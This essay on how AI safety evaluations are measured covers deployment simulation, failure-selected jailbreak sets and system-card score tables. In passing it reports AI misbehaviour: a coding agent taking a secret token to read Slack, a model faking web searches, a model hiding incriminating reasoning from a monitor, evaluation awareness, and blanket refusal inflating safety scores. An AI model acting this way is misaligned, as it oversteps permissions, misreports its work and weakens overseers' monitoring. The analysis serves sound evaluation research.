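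The best evidence so far comes from capability tests. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 models on 1,055 programming problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard. It estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and used that estimate to predict results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 beat the prediction by about 0.40 on the ability scale, enough to lift a pass rate from 18% to 25%. The effect is modest, and most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks in other data disappeared once the study allowed for a general rise in ability. But it's nearly as large as the 0.5 that separates the two models in the example above. A developer who linked a hard new test through easy old items would mistake this extra gain for a property of the new items and judge them easier than they are for older models.

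Test items that favour some models over others matter most when scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favoured some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal estimated ability. They then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark that favoured families least. The overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other, between 31% and 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. With random halves of the same composition, only 11% to 25% did. The size of this difference depended on the statistical method, and the fifth benchmark showed no excess over random halves. A one-point lead can therefore depend on which items are in the test, even when both models answer all of them. Keeping the same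 items for years would make comparisons consistent, but it would also preserve any advantage those items gave some families from the start.

Exam boards find bad anchors by comparing thousands of pupils' answers, but AI developers have far fewer models to compare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines the links between two versions of a test suite from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, and between two versions of a knowledge test. It estimates that detecting a 10% departure from the expected relationship would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. A typical system card compares at most about half a dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians designed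 the standard estimates.

Developers could ease the shortage of data by pooling results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing results item by item, which would let outsiders check anchor items across many companies' models. For a private safety test, a developer could publish an ID for each item and whether each model passed it, without publishing the prompt. Pooling would still require several companies to run some of the same items.

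### Safety may be several abilities

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't describe two models that are each safer in a different way. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the model with the higher ability must have the higher predicted chance of passing every item.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks break this rule. In the gpt-oss model card, o4-mini beat GPT-4o by 21 points on violent requests but trailed it by almost eight points on sexual content involving minors, and no single ability value for each model can produce both results. If the items within each category are equally difficult and a = 1, o4-mini's estimated ability is 1.15 higher than GPT-4o's in the first category and 0.90 lower in the second.

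Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", but caution that the names are summaries and that their data can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. Models that did well on two sets of harmful requests tended to do badly on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can thus raise its score on most safety tests by refusing more of everything. If all the anchors are harmful requests, linking would record the extra refusals as an increase in safety.

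Spagliardi and colleagues likewise note that a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, and they suggest versions of the theory with several abilities. A developer's simplest remedy is a separate scale for each behaviour, including unnecessary refusals, but each scale needs its own anchors. If a category has 50 items and the developer carries over a fifth of them, only ten items link the releases, and one changed response moves the anchor score by ten percentage points.

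## The case for testing on a representative sample of real use

How often a model gives real users harmful answers depends partly on what they ask. When a developer picks its own test items, the developer determines the mix of questions, so its scores could be perfectly linked across ten releases and still not show that rate. To learn the rate, someone has to sample real conversations and count the harmful answers.

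People outside the company mostly want to know how often a model breaks policy in real use. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, which is about 86,000 violations in a billion replies. The same model scored 0.982 on OpenAI's hard prompts about hate and harassment, but nobody can work out from that score how many users would be affected.

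A random sample also settles the argument over category shares, because users set them.

In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, welcomed OpenAI's shift towards testing on real traffic. For most disallowed content, he worries more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts. For example, he doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice.

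### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before a release, there are no public conversations with the new model to sample, so OpenAI replays conversations that people had with the previous one. For the representative-prompt tests in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new replies in conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the finished product because it has other safeguards.

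OpenAI called this method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. When GPT-5.4 Thinking replayed its own conversations, its misbehaviour rates differed from those in its original replies, so the replay added error.

By July 2026, OpenAI had developed the method into what it calls deployment simulation, and the GPT-5.6 card compares two replays:

1. OpenAI samples GPT-5.5 conversations at random from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data, leaving out multimodal conversations, such as those with images.
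2. It removes GPT-5.5's final reply from each conversation and keeps the earlier turns exactly as they were.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a new final reply, and so does GPT-5.5.
4. An automatic grader labels both sets of replies, and OpenAI compares the rates.
5. OpenAI also compares the rate in GPT-5.5's new replies with the rate in the replies users really received, which shows how much error the replay adds.

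GPT-5.5 answers again in the replay, even though its real replies are on file, so that any distortion from the replay affects both models and much of it cancels out when the two are compared. Web search, for example, may work differently in the replay.

The simulation predicted about the same overall rate of violations for the two models. Only two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The rise in sexual content did not show up on the hard prompts, where the score for that category went from 0.944 to 0.948. But OpenAI used a lenient threshold, a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and didn't correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, about one would look significant even if nothing had changed.

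### Do the forecasts come true?

A developer can check after release whether a forecast about real use was right, whereas a score on a hard test describes only the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked such forecasts for three releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, using about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their main forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

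They first asked whether each method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. Nine categories of disallowed content had both a simulation and a hard test. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in seven. Four of the 13 show how the methods can differ:

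| Release and category | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Failures on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |

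Extremism accounts for three of the hard test's six misses. Every model had a perfect score in that category, so the test couldn't predict any change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine of ten cases and the hard test in seven, which is a much weaker result. Still, the ties reflect a real failing of a saturated test, because extremist output became more common in two of the three releases and the hard test detected neither increase.

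The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average error (on the study's preregistered measure) was no lower. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a baseline that assumes no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

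Some forecasts were far off. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The typical error was already smaller than that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15.

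Calculator hacking is also one of the best arguments for sampling real use. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody had a test for it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, and concluded that the search would have caught the problem before release. A test built from known failures can't be expected to catch a new kind. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was fairly common.

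Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests. If models behave better when they suspect a test, replayed conversations should produce worse but more accurate safety scores.

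### Replaying employees' coding tasks

Testers can safely replay a chatbot's reply, but a coding agent deletes files, sends network requests and changes live systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat such work with real access could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools by writing the response that each command would have produced. The simulator can also run code in a reconstructed copy of the original workspace.

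OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn. An automatic monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. In one flagged case, an employee had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

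Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI later released GPT-6 Sol, it reported a similar run on 50,319 tasks:

| New model | Tasks | Flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Flags for new model | Reduction (approximate 95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) | 53% (30–69%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 66 (0.131%) | 42 (0.083%) | 36% (6–57%) |

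The margins are calculated as if the flags were independent. They are wide because even 50,000 tasks produce only a few dozen flags. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was almost the same in both runs, which suggests the tasks and the monitor were similar. The counts are too small to show whether Astra or GPT-6 Sol misbehaves less.

To check realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the judge did only slightly better than guessing. In an earlier experiment, Williams and colleagues raised this figure from 11.6% to 49.5% by giving the simulator more information, such as the original transcript and the state of the code at the time. They used GPT-5.4 as the judge, so Astra's lower figure may partly reflect GPT-5.6 Sol being better at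 telling the versions apart.

The comparison could still be distorted in ways the realism check doesn't cover. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness. The monitor is a bigger problem because it relies on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's other tests, several of which are based on what the models did, also favour Astra, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

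### When live results contradict the hard test

A developer can also run an A/B test, in which a small share of real users get the new model while others keep the old one, and compare the two models' rates of bad responses. This measures real use directly, including how people react to the new model's earlier replies. But it exposes users to the new model before the developer knows how its rate of bad responses compares with the old one's.

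OpenAI reported early A/B results alongside the hard-test results for the two GPT-5.1 models in November 2025. Each row compares the new model with its immediate predecessor:

| Model and behaviour | Hard test | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better (low confidence) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better (low confidence) |
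| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse (low confidence) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Better (high confidence) |

The two methods disagree in two of the four rows. The disagreement about emotional reliance in GPT-5.1 Thinking matters most, because it is the only A/B result in which OpenAI had high confidence. Users were encountering the problem less often, even though the decline on the hard test looked like an early warning.

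Both results could be correct. A new model could get worse at recovering from a conversation that has gone wrong but better at avoiding one. OpenAI's hard conversations start with bad replies already in place, so they would show only the decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a similar conflict. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during online testing. It promised to investigate the disparity.

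OpenAI gave no sample size for the online result, so the result is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues measured about 5 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the rate in this test was similar, OpenAI would have needed about 470,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A smaller test could easily have missed a real regression. A rise confined to long conversations with people in crisis, where a bad reply may do the most harm, would barely change the overall rate.

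### Which conversations improved by 65–80%?

A percentage reduction means little unless readers know which conversations the developer measured. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company wrote that the work had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%.

The addendum doesn't name the population behind that figure. It does contain hard-test scores for the versions of August and October, from which readers can calculate how much the failure rate fell:

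| Hard test | August failures | October failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

None of these reductions lies between 65% and 80%, so OpenAI probably based the headline claim on other conversations. A sample of real use seems the most likely source, but the addendum does not confirm this. OpenAI refers readers to a blog post for more about the work. The same update cut failures by between 44% and 95% depending on the test, and the headline claim does not summarise the table beneath it.

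### What a sample of traffic can't show

Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten cases, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 100,000. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

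Finding no cases isn't very reassuring either. In Astra's 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor assigned no level-4 flags, which are reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor were perfect, the true rate could be as high as about one in 18,000. That rate might be acceptable for harassment, but not for sabotage of a company's systems by an agent that runs millions of tasks. Mowshowitz's argument that rare failures matter little therefore works best when each failure does little harm. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing.

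Grading errors are already a problem on tests with scores near 100%, and at rates this low they can outnumber real violations. If a model breaks a policy in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000, the false flags add another 10 per 100,000, which doubles the measured rate. If the next model commits half as many real violations, the measured rate falls by only a quarter.

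Traffic also changes, because people ask for different things when schools reopen, when the news changes or when a new model can do more. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the misbehaviour rate in a typical category varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. Some of this variation came from updates to system prompts and other adjustments, but a developer still can't attribute every change in the live rate to the new model. Replaying the same conversations with both models removes this problem from the comparison, though the forecast can still be wrong if users make different requests of the new model.

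The sample is also less representative than its name implies. Williams and colleagues excluded people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and everything sent through the API, the interface other companies use to build on the models. Someone with harmful plans might well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample could understate the rate.

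Employees' coding tasks are even less like public use. OpenAI describes those results as an additional signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users. They could make a model look either less safe or safer than it would be in public use. Employees often run models at the highest reasoning effort, which OpenAI suspects made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to overstep its instructions. But employees presumably make few of the malicious requests that a public product receives.

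Rates from real use can also be as hard to compare between cards as scores on hard tests. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy in 56 of every 100,000 replies. The July estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. Most of this more than sixfold drop probably came from the new measurement. When OpenAI ran both models through the July simulation, harassment wasn't among the categories that changed significantly. OpenAI had also altered the simulation so much that it considered a fair check of its April forecasts infeasible.

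Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried replacing them with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. They identified the safer of two models in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside researcher could therefore use WildChat to notice a large discrepancy in a developer's figures, but not to verify a 40% change.

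## Do tests built from older models' failures exaggerate improvement?

Tests built from older models' failures can greatly exaggerate improvement. Developers often collect hard items from conversations that earlier models handled badly, because those items still leave room for improvement. But this selects for the older models' mistakes and not the new model's, so the new model can score far higher than an older one even if the two are equally safe.

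### When the new model fails on other items

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test items, and the old and new models each fail 50 of them, so both score 95%. Ten of the items they fail are the same, and each model fails 40 that the other passes.

The developer now builds a failure-selected set from the 50 items that the old model failed. The old model therefore scores 0% on it. The new model fails only the ten items that both models failed, so it scores 80%. Viewed alone, these results suggest an 80-point gain, even though the two models are equally safe.

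What they can't see is how the new model does on the 950 items that the old model passed. In this example it fails 40 of them, but it would score 80% on the selected set whatever that number was:

| New model's failures among the old model's 50 failures | New model's failures among the other 950 items | New model's score on the selected set | New model's score on all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
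| 10 | 10 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 90 | 80% | 90% |

In every row, the old model scores 0% on the selected set and 95% on all 1,000 items. A new model could therefore gain 80 points on the selected set while failing less than half as often as the old one across all the items, equally often, or twice as often. A bigger test would shrink the margin of error but not this bias.

The size of the false gain depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 5% of the original items. If they fail exactly the same items, both score 0% on the selected set and there is no false gain. If their failures are unrelated, the new model fails about 5% of the selected items and scores about 95%, while the old model scores 0%. The false gain can therefore be about as large as the old model's pass rate before selection, or larger if the new model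 is less likely than usual to fail the items the old model failed. This means the possible false gain is larger when the old model was safer.

Successive models from one company usually share data and training methods, so their failures probably overlap more than they would by chance. But developers also train new models to fix the failures they found in old ones, which reduces the overlap without necessarily making the new model safer elsewhere.

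### When the old model was unlucky

A language model's responses are partly random, so the same model can fail an item on one run and pass it on the next. If a model has a 2% chance of failing each of 900 easier items and a 50% chance of failing each of 100 harder ones, then on one run it will fail about 18 of the easier items and 50 of the harder ones, or 68 of the 1,000 in total.

The developer then keeps those 68 items and tests the same model on them again. The model fails 2% of the 18 easier items and half of the 50 harder ones, for a total of about 25 failures, or 37% of the set. The unchanged model's score has risen from 0% to 63%.

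Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 18 easier items got into the set only through bad luck, and luck also decided which of the harder items got in. In general, if p is the chance that the model fails a given item, then

expected failure rate on the re-run = (sum of p² over all items) / (sum of p over all items)

In this example that is 25.36 / 68. The rate reaches 100% only if the model fails each item either always or never. Keeping only the items that the model failed twice in a row helps somewhat. About 25 remain, and the model fails 49% of them on a third run.

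The developer can remove this effect by scoring the old model on fresh responses instead of the ones used to select the items. In this example, the baseline would be 63%, not 0%. But fresh responses don't correct for the two models failing on different items, because an old model that reliably fails the same 50 items will score 0% on them every time.

### From 5.8% to 97.3% on one set of jailbreaks

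In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports scores on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. One of them was GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to search for new attacks. The score is the percentage of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

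| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5 (8.3–14.9) | 12.1 (8.8–15.5) | 22.3 (18.1–26.5) | 38.0 (33.1–43.0) | 57.0 (51.9–62.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |
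| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8 (81.8–88.9) | 81.3 (77.0–84.9) | 89.5 (86.0–92.2) | 90.5 (87.1–93.1) | 79.8 (75.4–83.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) |

The interval widths suggest roughly 350 to 400 prompts in each category, so chance explains very little of the 91.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on high-risk biology. But the intervals don't include the effect of aiming the prompts at older models.

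OpenAI discloses that decision in the card. It calls the low scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected", because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models, and adds that these scores don't represent how the models perform on real traffic. Two days earlier, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about preparations for the release, gave cybersecurity scores of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol without that warning or an explanation of how the company had obtained the prompts.

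Regression to the mean probably accounts for little of the gap in biology. Suppose every high-risk prompt had made GPT-5.6 Sol fail once, and OpenAI then scored fresh responses. The model failed 94.2% of the time when scored, so its failures would have been almost completely repeatable. The 59% in cybersecurity is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say which earlier models the attackers targeted or whether it kept only the successful prompts. Many of those prompts may have worked only by luck, only against some other model, or never.

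Much more of the gain could come from the two models failing on different prompts. If the attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol on only 3% of their attempts and OpenAI kept the successes, an equally weak model with unrelated failures would score about 97%, which is what Astra scored. If they beat it on half of their attempts, that model would score about 50%, and the remaining 47 points would be real improvement. OpenAI could narrow this range considerably by publishing the attackers' success rate across all their attempts.

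#### What the held-out attacker guards against

As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data for Astra. Otherwise, Astra might have done well because it had learned one attacker's habits.

OpenAI doesn't publish separate scores for the two halves, but the totals limit what they could be. Astra failed 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if all those failures came from the held-out half, Astra would have passed 94.6% of that half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% overall, so it refused at most 11.6% of the held-out half. The gain on that half is therefore at least 83 points, and learned habits can't explain most of it.

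By the same arithmetic, the gain is at least 46 points for moderate violence, but no gain is guaranteed for severe violence or cybersecurity. In those two categories, the totals are consistent with Astra having no lead on the held-out half. This extreme case is unlikely, and separate scores for the two halves would rule it out.

However, the held-out attacker doesn't protect against selection, because it was also instructed to defeat past GPT models. Its prompts put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same disadvantage as the other prompts do.

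#### Comparing the GPT-6 models with each other

Comparisons among the three GPT-6 models, in the last three rows of the table, are less exposed to the bias. The attackers targeted past models, so none of the three faced prompts chosen for its own mistakes. On high-risk biology, Astra leads GPT-6 Sol by 11.5 points and GPT-6 Luna by 23.5, and none of the intervals overlap. OpenAI's plain biology requests couldn't have shown the gap between Astra and GPT-6 Sol, since both score 0.998 on the severe ones.

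Some bias may remain. If Luna behaves more like the older models than Astra does, Luna will share more of their failures, and the set will be harder for it than a neutral set of attacks would be. Readiness to refuse also affects the ranking. Luna beats GPT-6 Sol by almost eight points on cybersecurity, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

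### Do other tests show the same improvement in Astra?

If Astra really is much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, it should also do better on tests that nobody built to defeat GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports several results that help with this. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol fails | Astra fails | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology jailbreaks | 94.2% | 2.7% | 35 |
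| Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 41.0% | 8.5% | 4.8 |
| Severe biology requests | 5.7% | 0.2% | about 30 |
| Biology requests chosen by SecureBio | 33.8% | 17.1% | 2.0 |
| Gray Swan prompt injections, 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity requests in chat | 1.7% | 3.0% | 0.6 |

Gray Swan, an outside company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, tested both models on 1,810 prompt injections from its IPI Arena. The attacks succeeded against Astra at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

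Whether selection distorts this comparison depends on which models the attacks had already beaten. OpenAI describes the attacks only as "curated" and doesn't name those models. The attacks come from arenas held in the first quarter and April of 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Astra in September. Unless Gray Swan had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody can have chosen the attacks for its failures, so the attacks were new to both models. GPT-5.6 Sol may still share more weaknesses with the models of that spring than Astra does. This comparison is therefore likely to be fairer than the jailbreak table, but selection may still distort it.

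The Gray Swan figures are also uncertain because OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had equivalent protection. If it didn't, part of the threefold reduction came from the safeguards and not from the model.

OpenAI's own prompt-injection test showed a bigger relative gain. The success rate in resisting GPT-Red's attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an eighteenfold drop in failures. OpenAI had trained Astra on automated attacks of this kind, so it isn't surprising that the gain was larger than on an outsider's attacks. The two tests are also scored differently, since OpenAI averages over single attempts and Gray Swan allows 15.

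On biology, the plain requests support the jailbreak result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.7% of the severe ones and Astra 0.2%, a relative improvement close to that on the jailbreaks. The improvement was much smaller on requests that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, had marked for refusal, where Astra failed to refuse half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, against 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its gain came from greater general caution. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place and counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, though such answers can vary widely in how dangerous they are.

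The results were most mixed in cybersecurity. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the jailbreaks but slightly worse in ordinary chat, scoring 0.970 to Sol's 0.983. It also did slightly worse in one of two simulated agent tests and slightly better in the other. The small differences could be chance, and resisting a jailbreak isn't the same skill as handling a direct request. Even so, the results are roughly what one would expect if a new model had fixed its predecessor's known failures and developed a few new ones.

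The results make it very likely that Astra is harder to misuse for biology than GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't support quoting a 35-fold reduction in failures, or a 91.5-point gain, as the size of the improvement. On the two tests in the table that involve outside organisations, failures fell by a factor of two or three.

### Old mistakes in tests of bias and factual accuracy

Developers also build tests of other behaviours from earlier models' mistakes. OpenAI's name-fairness test uses more than 600 prompts that drew biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. A user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley, then asks for something like a fairy tale, and GPT-4o rates whether the model's responses to male and female names differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. Lower scores are better. OpenAI published scores of 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and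 found no statistically meaningful difference between them.

Selection doesn't obviously favour any of these three models over the others, because none of them is GPT-4o-mini. It would favour all three in a comparison with GPT-4o-mini.

The greater risk is in dividing each result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use, because a prompt that draws bias from GPT-4o-mini may not be difficult for a model released two years later. If GPT-5.5 Instant's biases had nothing to do with GPT-4o-mini's, these prompts would be no harder for it than any others. Its undivided result of about 0.10 would then be the right estimate for ordinary use, and the published figure would be ten times too low. The correct estimate is probably between the two, because some requests draw stereotypes from almost any model. OpenAI was still using the same prompts and dividing by ten for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Running each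 new model on a random sample of ordinary prompts would show whether ten is still the right divisor.

Building a test from an older model's failures can exaggerate the new model's improvement over that model. It can also make the new model's failure rate in ordinary use look too low, if the developer estimates that rate from test results using a conversion factor that suited the older model.

To test factual accuracy, OpenAI uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported an error. It measures whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. The second measure depends entirely on the older model's reported mistake. The first also counts new mistakes, but only within those conversations.

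The two measures can differ considerably. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported errors significantly less often. A developer that published only the repeat rate would make the new model look more accurate than it is, because a response that avoids the old error can contain a different one. The measures agree better for Astra. OpenAI found that it made substantially fewer errors of any kind than GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as fewer repeats.

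Even the broader measure covers only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong. It under-represents errors that sound plausible enough to escape notice, so a new model could make more of them without changing its score. In the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI partly addressed this by also testing the model on prompts representative of fact-heavy conversations and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It reported significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets. The July card for GPT-5.6 reports hallucination results only for conversations that users had flagged.

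### How one benchmark checked for filtering bias

Filtering can also favour the models that helped to build a test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of medical ethics. They put 3,350 harmful questions to five models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the models refused to answer. They then turned these questions into longer conversations meant to overcome a model's refusals, and had two other models rate each response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

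Unlike a failure-selected set, this filter keeps questions that some models handled well, so it could raise the scores of later models from the same five families.

Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage by comparing 15 models from those families with three models (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2) from families not used to build the test.

| Family | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
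| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |

Two of the five families scored well above the outsiders, one scored about the same, and two scored lower. The difference between the models' averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues concluded that Claude and GPT models score well because they are safer, not because of the filter.

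The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because a test with only three outside models could easily miss a moderate bias. A bootstrap, which recalculates the difference on many random resamples of the data, gave a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points in favour of the filter's families. That interval just excludes zero and allows for an advantage of two points on a ten-point scale. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect. Even with more models, the comparison couldn't separate a filtering advantage from a real difference in safety between families.

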